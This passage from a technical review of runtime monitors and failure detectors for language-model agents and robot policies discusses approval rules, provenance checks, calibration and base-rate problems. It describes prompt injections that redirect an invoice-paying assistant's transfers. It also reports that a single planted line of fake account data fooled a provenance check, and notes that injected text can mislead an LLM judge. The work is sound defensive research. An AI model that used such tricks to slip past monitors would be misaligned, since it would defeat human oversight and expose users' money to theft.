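With only 123 benign runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the overall false alarm rate is 22.0 to 37.8 per cent. Even the lower end is too high for a gate. At the measured rates, about 95 per cent of alarms would be false if 2 per cent of runs contained a successful attack. Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the rules only to select runs for a person to review.

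The false alarms occur because none of the recorded AgentDojo runs contains an approval. The rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" therefore flags every transfer, including those the user requested. A list of risky words would have given the same verdicts without any temporal logic. In banking, benign tasks and attacks both involve moving money, so the rules flagged 19 of the 24 benign banking runs in the table.

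An AgentDojo user sends one message at the start and has no later turn to approve anything, so better record-keeping would not have been enough to test approval rules. In STAC the user can reply, but only three of the 483 chains contain an approval before the harmful step. Neither collection has timestamps, so a rule such as "approval within the last 24 hours" can't be tested on either.

Approvals do appear in the record when the set-up requires them. In τ-bench, a benchmark whose agents must get the user's confirmation before they change anything, 52.5 per cent of 1,980 recorded runs contain the user's permission before the change. But τ-bench has no attacks, so it can't show how many attacks the rules would catch.

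The results also depend on how the software sorted tools into types, which it did by looking for words in their names. "Ack", for "acknowledge", was among the words that marked an approval. It also matched "slack", so inviting somebody to Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in that run. Fixing this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6 to 70.1 per cent. Other ways of sorting the tools gave detection rates from 69.0 to 79.9 per cent and false alarm rates from 26.0 to 43.9 per cent, so the headline figures are fairly rough.

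### How early the warnings came

In 52.4 per cent of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7 per cent a rule fired at that call, and in 29.9 per cent no rule fired. A gate could have stopped the harmful call in the first two groups, but a monitor that only reports would have been useful mainly in the first group. In STAC a rule fired early in only 11.8 per cent of the 483 chains, because the harmful step comes last.

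Some of the early warnings were probably coincidental, because the rules also flag legitimate actions. An alarm before the harmful call may have been about a payment the user wanted. A person who reviewed that alarm and found nothing wrong might have let the run continue.

The monitor in this study was applied to completed runs, so no agent could react to it. A live agent whose transfer failed might ask the user for approval, give up, or try to get the same result with another tool. The study therefore measures how often the monitor would have raised an alarm, not how many attacks a gate would have prevented or how many legitimate tasks it would have ruined.

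### Where a value came from

Two of the banking runs contain the same three calls: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. In one, the money goes to a supplier whose account number also appears in the past transactions. In the other, it goes to an account number that appears only in the text of an email. The final call looks equally normal in both runs. Provenance, the record of where a value came from, distinguishes them.

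Kekatos and colleagues replaced the general payment rule with one that flags a transfer only if the payee never appeared as a sender or recipient in earlier account data. On the GPT-4o banking runs, false alarms fell from 11 of 25 benign runs to 6, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2 to 70.0 per cent. These numbers are small, but across 700 benign banking runs by many models, the new rule removed 75 false alarms. The change seems worthwhile, though six false alarms in 25 runs would still annoy most users.

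A provenance check is only as trustworthy as the record it reads, and outsiders can write to parts of an agent's record. The first version of the check accepted anything formatted like account data, wherever it appeared, so an added line could mislead the check without also having to mislead the language model. When the researchers added a single such line to the recordings, the check cleared 94 per cent of the banking runs it had previously flagged, and a similar check on email recipients cleared 99 per cent.

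The repair is to bind each value to the lookup that produced it. When the agent requests its account history, the software labels the request and gives the answer the same label. A payee then counts as known only if it appears in the answer to such a request. A planted line answers no request, so it no longer counts, however convincing its format. With this change the misleading line cleared none of the flagged runs, and neither detection nor the false alarm rate changed. (The assistant also requests its emails, so the developer has to specify that reading the inbox is not a lookup of this kind.)

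Kekatos and colleagues tested only one family of attacks. Binding would not help against an attacker who had taken over the bank's lookup tool or could forge the request itself. On recordings without the added line, the weak and repaired checks gave identical results, so a developer can tell which one they have built only by including an attacker in the test.

### A record with twelve fields

Kekatos and colleagues propose that software should record twelve fields for every event. The table fills them in for the hypothetical payment to Acme.

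| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Monday, 15:00 |
| Session | This month's invoice run |
| Actor | The assistant |
| Tool | The bank's payment tool |
| Action | Transfer money |
| Object | Acme's invoice |
| Recipient | Acme's account number |
| Source | The account lookup that returned this number |
| Trust domain | The bank's own records |
| Approval | The user's approval at 9:00 on Monday |
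| State before | Invoice unpaid |
| State after | Invoice paid |

With these fields, a monitor could check that the approval is recent and for the right payee, and that the account number came from the bank and not from an email. The software that runs the agent already has these fields when it makes the call, so recording them should add little overhead. AgentDojo and STAC record the tool and the action, and often the object or the recipient, but almost none of the other fields.

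The list has no separate field for the amount, which is needed to check the assistant's 500-euro rule, so a developer would have to add one or store the amount with the object. It also omits the phase, which Ferrando's format includes, although an unchanged state could suggest that a gate blocked the call.

### When the readings are wrong

A tool call either happened or didn't, but a sensor reading is only an estimate. Finkbeiner, Fränzle and colleagues (2026), in *Stream-based Online and Offline Monitoring under Measurement Noise*, split the error into two parts, following an international standard:

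measured value = true value + fixed offset + random error

The offset comes from calibration and stays the same for the whole run, while the random error changes with every reading. The engineer doesn't know either one but sets a limit on the size of each.

Suppose the rover's radiation sensor has an offset of at most 5 and a random error of at most 3. If it reads 245, the true value is between 237 and 253. The rover must leave if the true value reaches 250, so this reading isn't enough to determine whether it has to. A monitor that ignores the error would report that the rover is safe.

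One option is to raise the alarm whenever a violation is possible, which here means at any reading of 242 or more. This catches every violation as long as the errors stay within their bounds, but it adds false alarms. RLola, the monitoring language that Finkbeiner and colleagues introduce, lets the engineer choose how much of the range of possible values must lie beyond the limit before the alarm is raised. They use 65 per cent in their example of a warehouse robot that has to stay in its working area. For the rover, that setting would delay the alarm until the reading passed 252.4, which is above the limit, so an engineer should choose a much lower percentage for radiation.

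Tracking the two errors separately makes some verdicts more precise. If one reading is 240 and the next is 246, a monitor that treats each as an independent range of plus or minus 8 can conclude only that the radiation changed by between −10 and +22. But the offset is the same in both readings, so it cancels when the monitor subtracts them. Only the random errors remain, so the change lies between 0 and 12, and the monitor can rule out a fall. RLola does this by carrying each unknown error through the calculation as a symbol.

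The shared offset can also expose a violation that no single reading shows. In one recorded path of the warehouse robot, neither of two suspicious positions was far enough out to raise an alarm. The robot could have been within bounds at the first position only if the offset was positive, but the measurement at the second ruled that out, so the robot must have left its area at some point. The online monitor missed this because detecting it would have required storing the equations for every past step. An offline check of the full recording found the violation.

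Each new reading adds another unknown error, so an online monitor has to keep merging these errors into a simpler range that is slightly too wide. Krsmanović, Kohn and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Zonotope Reduction*, point out that this widening can cause false alarms but can't hide a violation. They reduced the false alarms on a simulated robot arm by choosing the best merging method at each step instead of using one throughout. The guarantee that no violation is hidden depends on the error limits being right. The drifting sensor that reads 90 when the true value is 260 has an error far outside any plausible limit, so this kind of monitor would report that the rover is definitely safe.

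### When readings are late or missing

Some events arrive in the wrong order or not at all. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson and Logan (2026) mention out-of-order messages from the Mars Science Laboratory (the Curiosity rover mission) and lost drone telemetry that causes spurious readings, and say that engineers have to adjust monitors by hand as a result. In ROS, a publisher can choose "best effort" delivery, which never resends a lost message, so a monitor on such a topic may miss messages that other nodes receive.

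Even when no data is missing, sensors report at different rates. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *A ROS Adapter for RTLola*, flew a drone whose camera software looked for people near the landing site about three times a second, and whose laser scanner looked for objects about 20 times a second. The monitor confirmed a person only if the scanner had found an object in the same place within the last 200 milliseconds. The matching scan sometimes arrived after the camera's detection, so the researchers delayed the detections slightly before checking them.

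When an event may be missing, a cautious monitor checks every run that fits the events it received, and gives a definite verdict only if all those runs lead to the same one. If the assistant requests a transfer just after a gap in the record, the lost event might have been the approval, so the verdict is "undecided". A gate must still allow or block the transfer, so the developer has to choose in advance what it does in such cases. Ferrando's software marks a monitor as out of sync after a gap, so that the monitor does not continue from an outdated state.

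A monitor can also give a best guess with a confidence level. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes one that always answers true or false in this way, even for rules like "every request is eventually answered", which otherwise never get a verdict. The monitor treats the system as a Markov chain with unknown probabilities, finds the chain most likely to have produced the trace so far, and works out whether that chain would satisfy the rule. The confidence level means little if the probabilities change during the run, as they may when an attacker takes control of the agent.

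## Learning from past runs what failure looks like

A learned detector learns to recognize failure from recordings of past runs, whereas a written rule requires someone to define failure in advance. Failure is hard to define for a robot arm that folds cloth or stacks plates, because the arm can miss the object, drop it, freeze or swing about in empty space, and each of these looks different in a different kitchen.

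Much recent research concerns robots controlled by a policy, here a neural network that turns camera images into movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy that also takes instructions in plain language, so it can attempt tasks it has never practised. *SAFE* (2025), which introduced a failure detector for these models, reports success rates of 80 to 90 per cent on familiar tasks and 30 to 60 per cent on new ones.

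### Learning only from acceptable runs

An anomaly detector learns what acceptable runs look like and gives a higher score to anything that looks less like them. It usually works on features, the list of numbers into which a neural network condenses an image or a situation. Researchers compute the anomaly score in several ways:

- **Distance.** The detector stores the features from acceptable runs and measures how far the new ones are from their nearest neighbours. If the nearest stored point is (2, 1), a new point at (2, 2) scores 1 and a new point at (6, 4) scores 5.
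- **Density.** A model estimates how likely these features would be in an acceptable run, and the score rises as the likelihood falls.
- **Reconstruction error.** A network learns to reproduce data from acceptable runs, and its error becomes the score, because it tends to do worse on data unlike any it has practised on. In a related method, random network distillation, a network learns to copy the outputs of a second network with fixed random weights. It copies well only on familiar inputs.

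Anomaly detectors are attractive because they need no examples of failure. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, argue that producing failures on purpose can endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that a robot can fail in too many ways for anyone to collect and label them all.

The main objection to detecting failures by comparing runs with past successes is that a robot can also succeed in a new situation. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, tested this with two simulated robots that close a box. When he changed the box's dimensions beyond anything in the policy's training, the robots still succeeded in 41 per cent of runs. Three detectors that compared features with those of past successes flagged all of these successful runs. Such a detector would be of little use for a policy meant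 to take on new tasks.

### Learning from failures as well

A supervised detector trains on runs that people have labelled as successes or failures, and learns to tell them apart. It can ignore novelty that doesn't affect the outcome. However, somebody has to collect the failures, which is easy and safe with a simulated robot arm but not with an assistant that has access to a bank account.

SAFE is a supervised detector that reads the policy's own hidden features. It works as follows:

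1. The researchers run the policy on several tasks and label each run as a success or a failure. They don't mark when a failure began.
2. At each step, SAFE takes the features from the policy's final layer, just before the policy turns them into a movement.
3. A network of only one or two layers converts these features into a number between 0 and 1.
4. SAFE adds this number to those from earlier steps, which gives a running failure score.
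5. If the score crosses a threshold, SAFE raises an alarm, and the robot can stop or a person can take over.

Suppose the robot drops a pot at the third step and the network's outputs are 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.9. The running score is then 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.8. Since each output is below 1, the score after t steps, written s(t), is always below t. Training minimises the sum of t − s(t) over the steps of failed runs and the sum of s(t) over the steps of successful ones, which pushes the scores of failed runs up and those of successful runs down. (A second version replaces the running sum with a network that has a memory, and its score stays between 0 and 1.)

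A detector trained on past runs can work on new tasks only if failures at different tasks look similar in the policy's internal features. In a plot of one policy's features on ten tasks, those from failing runs gathered in the same region, whatever the task. In one run, the features moved into this region only when the robot dropped a pot.

The researchers measured performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 50 per cent, and a perfect detector would get 100. The table compares SAFE with the best distance-based detector on tasks that SAFE had not trained on. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are vision-language-action models, and LIBERO and SimplerEnv are sets of simulated tasks.

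| Policy and tasks | SAFE | Nearest-neighbour distance |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 73.5 | 69.5 |
| π0-FAST, LIBERO | 80.4 | 84.6 |
| π0, LIBERO | 73.3 | 70.3 |
| π0, SimplerEnv | 84.8 | 71.3 |
| Average | 78.0 | 73.9 |

Most of SAFE's lead comes from SimplerEnv, where only one task for each type of robot was new. On the three LIBERO rows, its average lead is less than one point. The comparison also doesn't show that labelled failures help, because the distance-based detector used them too. Its score was the distance to past successes minus the distance to past failures.

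Later studies disagree about which family does better. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on new tasks with OpenVLA and reported a balanced accuracy of 77.5 per cent for SAFE and 50.9 per cent for random network distillation. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) used the same policy and the same set of tasks, but reported 68.7 per cent for SAFE and 71.5 per cent for random network distillation. Each team recorded its own runs and adapted the detectors itself, which evidently matters as much as the choice of family.

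A supervised detector probably also needs failures from a good range of tasks. SAFE was originally trained on seven of the ten LIBERO tasks. When *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trained it on three, SAFE's AUC on new tasks with OpenVLA was 54.5, barely better than the 50 expected from guessing.

### Setting the threshold

A detector needs a threshold score above which it raises an alarm. Conformal calibration sets this threshold using a calibration set of successful runs that the detector did not train on. For example, a developer might have 99 such runs and tolerate false alarms on 5 per cent of successful runs.

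1. Run the detector on all 99 runs and note the peak score in each.
2. Sort the 99 peaks from smallest to largest.
3. Add one to the number of runs and multiply by the share that should raise no alarm, rounding up if necessary. Here that gives 100 × 0.95 = 95.
4. Set the threshold at the 95th smallest peak.

This works because, if a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the 99, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The run raises an alarm only if its peak lands in the top five, so the probability of a false alarm is at most 5 per cent. This limit covers the whole run, not just a single moment, because the calculation uses the peak. It also holds however the detector computes its score.

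The 5 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have collected. With 99 runs, about one set in ten will give a true rate above 8 per cent. A 5 per cent guarantee requires at least 19 runs. With ten, even a threshold at the highest of the ten peaks allows false alarms on one successful run in eleven. Agia's and Römer's teams each had only ten calibration runs for their real robots.

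This procedure does not guarantee that the detector will catch failures. A detector that produced random numbers would satisfy it just as well, flagging about 5 per cent of successes and 5 per cent of failures. A guarantee about failures would require a calibration set of failures, and would cover only failures like those in the set.

The guarantee also lapses when conditions change. SAFE sets its threshold on familiar tasks and then monitors unfamiliar ones, so in the very situation for which its developers designed it, the 5 per cent is a target and not a promise. (SAFE uses a threshold that varies over the course of the run, because scores in successful runs vary too. The guarantee for this version is otherwise the same.)

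### Sentinel's two checks

Sentinel, introduced in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024), runs one check on what the robot plans and another on what it achieves, and stops the robot if either raises an alarm. It doesn't compare the current situation with past ones. It needs successful runs for calibration, but no failures.

The check on plans looks for erratic behaviour. The policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first few, and then plan again. If a robot plans ten movements and carries out four, the last six in the old plan cover the same moments as the first six in the new one. A robot can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but if successive plans keep switching between the two, it may well hit the obstacle.

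Comparing one old plan with one new plan would be misleading, because a policy that can go either way may produce a left-hand plan and then a right-hand one by chance. The check, called STAC, therefore draws a whole batch of plans each time and measures the statistical distance D between the old batch and the new one over the moments they share. Its score is the running total of these distances:

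score = D(plans 1, plans 2) + D(plans 2, plans 3) + …

In the box-closing task with altered boxes, STAC caught 99 per cent of failures and flagged 7 per cent of successes. The feature-based detectors flagged all of those successes.

A robot can have consistent plans and still stall or put an object in the wrong place. Sentinel's other check sends a video of the run so far to a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images. The prompt gives the task, the time elapsed and the time limit, and asks the model to reason about the robot's progress before answering "ok" or "failure". Agia used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, for the box-closing task. It flagged every successful run when given only a single image, but only 9 per cent of them when given the video.

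GPT-4o took 14 seconds on average to answer. Agia argues that this delay is acceptable because a stalled robot seldom needs immediate intervention, and STAC handles the erratic robots that do. In simulated runs where most failures involved a stalled or misdirected robot, STAC alone caught 44 per cent of failures. STAC and GPT-4o together caught 93 per cent, with false alarms on 7 per cent of successful runs.

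Agia also tested Sentinel on a real robot that pushes a chair under a table. It caught all ten failures and wrongly flagged one of ten successes. This is a good result, but the test was small. A detector that catches 80 per cent of failures would catch all ten in about one in nine such tests.

### How early the alarms come

Agia presents Sentinel as a way to detect failures as they happen, not to predict them. Römer and colleagues found that detectors using running totals, as STAC does, tend to raise alarms late. A failed run often continues until the time limit, so its total keeps growing after a successful run would have ended, and the detector identifies the failure largely by the run's length. SAFE's running sum may have the same weakness.

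Their own detector, FIPER, adds up scores over a short window of recent steps instead. It combines two anomaly scores:

- how unfamiliar the robot's observations are, which it measures by random network distillation on the policy's features
- how uncertain the policy's planned movements are, which it measures by their entropy

Entropy is a better measure here than the spread of the plans. If half the plans pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the spread is large, but the entropy is fairly low because the plans form two clear groups. Entropy is high when the plans are scattered with no clear groups.

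FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores are above their thresholds. This addresses the objection about new tasks, because a policy that can handle an unfamiliar scene should still produce definite plans. When either score alone could raise the alarm, FIPER caught at least 93 per cent of failures but also flagged more than half of the successful runs.

Across five tasks, two of them on real robots, FIPER raised its alarms on average 30 per cent of the way through the time allowed, compared with 42 per cent for STAC and 35 per cent for logpZO, a density-based detector. FIPER also had the highest balanced accuracy, at 78 per cent, compared with 68 and 69 per cent for the other two. But its early warnings depended on the type of threshold.

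| FIPER's threshold | Failures caught | Successes flagged | Average alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, from peak scores | 59% | 13% | 45% |
| Varies over the run, with guarantee | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Varies over the run, no guarantee | 91% | 35% | 30% |

The headline figures come from the bottom row, where FIPER flagged more than a third of successful runs. Even the thresholds with a guarantee gave more false alarms than the 1 to 10 per cent the researchers had specified, probably because the test included successful runs with altered objects and positions and the calibration set did not.

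A detector can warn earlier still if it evaluates a movement before the robot makes it. Liu and colleagues' ReAP trains a network on labelled successes and failures to estimate risk from camera images. A second network uses the current image features and the policy's proposed movements to predict what the features will be afterwards. ReAP then estimates the risk of that predicted future and raises an alarm if either the present or the future risk is too high. The proposed movements contribute to the second network's predictions, as its balanced accuracy fell from 76.4 to 66.5 per cent when they were replaced with movements from another run of the same task.

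Liu and colleagues compared these detectors on eight simulated tasks with π0.5, a successor to π0. They counted a missed failure as an alarm at the end of the run, so the times are not comparable with those in the FIPER table. The last column includes the 67 milliseconds the policy itself takes.

| Detector | Trains on failures | Balanced accuracy | Average alarm time | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
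| STAC | No | 55.4% | 35% | 224 ms |
| FIPER | No | 81.5% | 49% | 225 ms |
| SAFE | Yes | 66.8% | 61% | 67 ms |
| ReAP | Yes | 78.5% | 31% | 81 ms |

STAC's alarms came early, but with a balanced accuracy close to 50 per cent they were hardly better than guesses. FIPER was the most accurate and ReAP the earliest. ReAP looks like the best compromise between accuracy and earliness, though its developers ran the comparison, and SAFE did slightly better on a combined measure of the two in a real cloth-folding task. The monitors also differ a lot in how much computing time they add. SAFE adds almost none because it reuses numbers the policy has already computed, while STAC and FIPER more than triple the time per step because they sample many plans.

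### Marking when a failure begins

An alarm halfway through a run could be early or late, depending on when the failure began. SAFE's training ignores that timing. If a robot picks up a carrot correctly and then misses the bowl, SAFE treats the good grasp as an example of failure because the run ended badly. Ma and colleagues show one run in which SAFE's alarm came clearly too early and another in which it came clearly too late.

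Park and colleagues address the problem without extra labels. Their detector, Hide-and-Seek, trains on pairs of runs, one failed and one successful. Training pushes the highest step score in the failed run above the highest in the successful run, while allowing the other steps to score low. Another training term finds the sharpest rise in each failed run's score and widens the gap between the average scores before and after it. On new tasks, Hide-and-Seek's balanced accuracy was 83.4 per cent with OpenVLA, compared with 77.5 for SAFE, and 89.2 per cent with π0, compared with 80.1 for SAFE.

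Ma and colleagues instead asked people to mark the moment of failure, but only in a small share of the runs. Their detector, FailureSpot, first trains on rough signals that need no labels, such as plans that contradict each other or movements close to zero. People then label the runs it is least certain about. With π0, its AUC for telling failing moments from normal ones on new tasks was 90.5, compared with 76.6 for SAFE. At its most accurate threshold, the average alarm came slightly before the average start of the failure. With OpenVLA it did no better than SAFE, possibly because that policy plans only one movement at a time, leaving no overlapping plans to compare.

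### Learned detectors for software agents

The same methods apply to software agents, with tool calls in place of movements. *TraceAegis* (2025) describes an anomaly detector that extracts constraints from an agent's past normal traces and reports violations of them. The paper also introduces a benchmark of thousands of normal and abnormal behaviours in healthcare and corporate procurement.

For the invoice-paying assistant, past traces might show that it always looked up a supplier's account before paying. A detector that learned this pattern could flag a payment made without a lookup, even though nobody had written that rule. An engineer can read such a constraint and delete it if the pattern was a coincidence, which is harder to do with a distance between features. The objection about new tasks still applies, because the first time the user asks for a refund, the order of the calls may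 match no past run. The history must also be clean, because the detector will treat the pattern of any unnoticed injection as normal.

Robotics researchers adopted supervised detectors trained on a model's hidden features from work on language models, where small networks learn to separate truthful answers from invented ones. A developer who runs the assistant's model could train such a detector on labelled runs. With only rented access to the model, the developer may still be able to get the probabilities of its output words, but similar probabilities predicted robot failures poorly, with average AUCs of 54 to 62 on SAFE's new tasks.

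Alternatively, a second language model can score the trace. The developer gives this judge the user's request, the trace so far and a description of unacceptable behavior, and asks for a score from 0 to 100. The judge needs no examples of past failures, and it may catch things that no rule covers, such as the assistant sending the user's home address to a stranger. But it also reads any text that an attacker has planted in the trace, so an injection might mislead the judge as well as the agent.

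A judge's score needs calibration like any other. The developer can score 99 acceptable runs, take the highest score from each, and use the 95th smallest of these peaks as the threshold. The developer must repeat this after changing the judge's model or instructions. Coarse scores can also cause missed failures. If ten of the acceptable runs peak at 80 and none goes higher, the threshold is 80, and a failure that also scores 80 raises no alarm.

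Tests on robots provide some evidence of how well such judges work. Park and colleagues compared Hide-and-Seek with a small vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, that judged the video of the run at every step. The judge's balanced accuracy was 71.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for Hide-and-Seek. Each judgement took the model 2.3 seconds and Hide-and-Seek a thousandth of a second. The test may somewhat understate what such judges can do, because a single "failure" answer at any step marked the whole run as a failure, and a larger model might do better. The delay would also matter less for the assistant, which can wait a few seconds before a payment.

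## Why learned detectors raise false alarms and miss new failures

The base-rate problem that Axelsson described gets worse as failures become rarer. Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and 10 of them fail. A detector catches 95 per cent of the failures and flags 2 per cent of the acceptable runs, which is better than any robot detector in the previous section achieved on new tasks.

- Real alarms: 10 × 0.95 = 9.5
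- False alarms: 9,990 × 0.02 = 199.8
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 / 209.3 = 4.5 per cent

Catching more failures hardly helps, because even a detector that caught all ten would raise the share only to 4.8 per cent. For half the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1 per cent, or one acceptable run in a thousand. In general, if b is the base rate, d the share of failures caught and f the false alarm rate, then

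share of alarms that are real = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The same detector looks very different as the base rate changes.

| Runs that fail | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.5% |
| 1% | 32% |
| 10% | 84% |
| 50% | 98% |

These rates are per run. If the 2 per cent rate applied to each tool call instead, and errors were independent, about a third of acceptable runs with 20 calls would contain at least one false alarm.

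### When most runs fail

A high base rate causes the opposite problem by letting a nearly useless monitor get an excellent score. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) built a monitor from past runs of language-model agents. Their software labels each message or tool call, for example as "search" or "edit", and creates one state for each label, plus a starting state. It draws an arrow from one state to another if the second label directly followed the first in past runs, but drops most arrows based on a single occurrence. If an agent searches, edits and searches again, both searches are the same state, so the run becomes a loop.

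For SWE-agent, which tries to fix reported software bugs, the automaton has 25 states. The monitor follows each new run through the automaton and raises an alarm mainly when the run keeps looping. It caught 95.5 per cent of failures, and 85.9 per cent of its alarms were for runs that did fail. Its F1 score, which combines these two percentages, was 0.904. On average, it caught failures about a third of the way through the run.

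However, 84.3 per cent of these runs fail, so flagging every run would give an F1 of 0.914, slightly above the monitor's. Lift is the share of alarms that are real divided by the base rate of failure, so random alarms have a lift of 1. The monitor's lift was 85.9 / 84.3, or 1.02. The figures also imply that the monitor flagged about 84 per cent of the successful runs.

The table shows the monitor's results on SWE-agent and three other collections of runs. τ²-bench is the successor to τ-bench, and SWE-smith is a synthetic set of coding tasks.

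| Runs | Failures caught | Alarms that were real | F1 | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 95.5% | 85.9% | 0.904 | 1.02 |
| τ²-bench, airline | 79.2% | 76.0% | 0.776 | 1.27 |
| τ²-bench, retail | 60.0% | 31.0% | 0.409 | 0.95 |
| SWE-smith | 100% | 16.0% | 0.276 | 1.00 |

Cho and colleagues take the two highest F1 scores as evidence that the monitor works, but only the airline result is clearly better than random alarms. They acknowledge the base-rate problem on SWE-agent and also report a fairer measure. A quarter of the way through a run, the automaton's features predicted failure with an AUC of 66, compared with 50 for guessing. The automaton therefore provides some information about failure, but much less than an F1 of 0.904 suggests.

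A stricter threshold on looping makes better use of that information. At the strictest setting tested, the monitor raised no false alarms on SWE-agent and caught 11.3 per cent of failures. The paper suggests using this setting to reset a stuck agent automatically, which seems reasonable for an agent that fails this often. But the test set contained only about 63 successful runs, so the true false alarm rate could be 4 or 5 per cent. At that rate, nearly every reset of an agent that fails once in a thousand runs would interrupt a good run.

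### When conditions change

Conformal calibration limits false alarms only if new successful runs come from the same conditions as the calibration runs. Suppose that 5 per cent of successful runs in the calibration conditions peak above the threshold of 0.70, and 20 per cent peak above 0.60. If clutter on the table then adds 0.10 to every score, the detector will flag 20 per cent of successful runs, four times the intended rate. A change that lowered every score would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more failures.

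*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) calls this kind of change a covariate shift. Some inputs become more or less common, but the right answer for each input stays the same. One example is a camera system that learned from daytime pictures and now works at night. A fault can also cause the shift, such as a worn sensor mounting that vibrates or a program that reads Fahrenheit temperatures as Celsius.

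The same warning sign can also mean different things on different tasks. Cho and colleagues found that failed SWE-agent runs contained about twice as many loops as successful ones (54.8 compared with 25.3). But on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, successful runs looped more (9.9 compared with 6.4), possibly because an agent has to explore a website to find what it needs. A rule that used looping to detect the coding agent's failures would therefore tend to flag successful browsing runs.

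Even replacing the agent's language model can weaken a detector. On τ²-bench, failure detectors had an average AUC of 87.7 on runs from the same model as their training data, but 78.6 on runs from a different model. A developer who updates the invoice-paying assistant's model should therefore expect to recalibrate its detector, and perhaps retrain it.

### Preparing a detector for change

An obvious remedy is to include changed conditions in the training and calibration runs. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) did this for SAFE, the detector that reads a robot policy's hidden features. They changed the scene or the wording of ordinary tasks and ran the same policy again. For example, they put a plush toy on the table, or replaced "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" with "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl". They labelled each new run a success or a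 failure and added the runs to SAFE's training set, its calibration set or both.

The real-robot test used an arm controlled by π0 or π0-FAST. Test runs included new objects and tasks, clutter, and different lighting and starting positions. The table gives F1 scores averaged over nine settings, with nominal false alarm limits from 10 to 90 per cent.

| Detector | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess failure | 0.732 | 0.765 |
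| SAFE | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Changed runs in training only | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Changed runs in calibration only | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| SAFECAST (changed runs in both) | 0.541 | 0.805 |

SAFE scored below "always guess failure" with both policies. SAFECAST beat that baseline with π0-FAST but not with π0. As with SWE-agent, the baseline scores well because failures were common (its scores imply that about 58 and 62 per cent of the runs failed), though nobody would want a monitor that stops every run. But SAFE's results with π0 are poor even without that comparison. At a nominal limit of 10 per cent, one of the few practical settings in the average, its F1 was 0.169, which means it caught roughly one failure in ten. SAFECAST raised the F1 to 0.303.

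Rajaprakash and colleagues also report areas under the ROC curve (AUCs), such as 0.26 for SAFE and 0.38 for SAFECAST with π0. These areas cover only the part of the curve that their thresholds reached, so they aren't comparable with the AUCs in other papers, and 0.26 doesn't mean worse than guessing, as it would for a full curve. Even the comparison between SAFE and SAFECAST is a little doubtful, because a detector that raises more alarms at the same settings covers more of the curve and therefore has a larger area.

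In simulation, a detector that used every variation the team had devised, including different lighting and table textures, generally did worse than one that used only extra objects and reworded instructions. SAFECAST also does not restore the conformal guarantee, as its developers acknowledge. It makes the calibration runs more like the runs the robot will encounter, but someone still has to guess what those will be.

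### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

Anomaly detectors treat unfamiliarity as a sign of danger. In one test by Cho and colleagues, the two came apart completely. They scored each run by how much of it the automaton could follow. This score separated an agent's own runs from those of a different agent perfectly, with an AUC of 100, but it separated successful runs from failed ones no better than a coin toss. (The automaton had learned from failed runs as well as successful ones, so ordinary ways of failing were familiar to it.)

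Errors on familiar inputs have a different cause from errors on unfamiliar ones. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car that reads European traffic signs. It may fail on a Chinese sign, which its designers never intended it to handle, or on a rare European sign that appears in only a few training pictures. It may also fail on a sign that was in the training data but the model never properly learned. A check for unfamiliar inputs is unlikely to catch this last kind of error.

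An experiment on aircraft landing shows how large the difference can be. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, trained a network to find the runway in computer-generated pictures of a landing approach. They added three monitors:

- The flight monitor rejects a picture if the aircraft's position or angle is outside the range for a normal approach.
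- The appearance monitor rejects a picture if its brightness, saturation, amount of detail or number of edges is extreme compared with the training pictures.
- The internal monitor rejects a result if values inside the network are unlike those from past correct detections.

The network made errors on 20.2 per cent of 2,212 test pictures.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Rejections that were errors |
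|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Appearance | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Internal | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

The network would also have been wrong about roughly 20 per cent of pictures rejected at random, so the flight and appearance monitors were hardly better than chance here. The network was right about most of the unfamiliar pictures, and most of its errors were on pictures that looked ordinary. With all three monitors on, the system threw away correct results for 31 per cent of all pictures. Dario and colleagues conclude that false alarms are still too frequent for safety-critical use.

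The appearance monitor was far more useful when the researchers damaged the pictures. With heavy noise, the network failed on 82 per cent of them, and the monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every picture. It was almost as strict with mild noise, rejecting 99.8 per cent of pictures even though the network was right on 68 per cent of them. This caution does little harm if such noise is very rare, but it makes the system unusable if the aircraft's camera is normally slightly noisy.

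### What ordinary runs cannot teach

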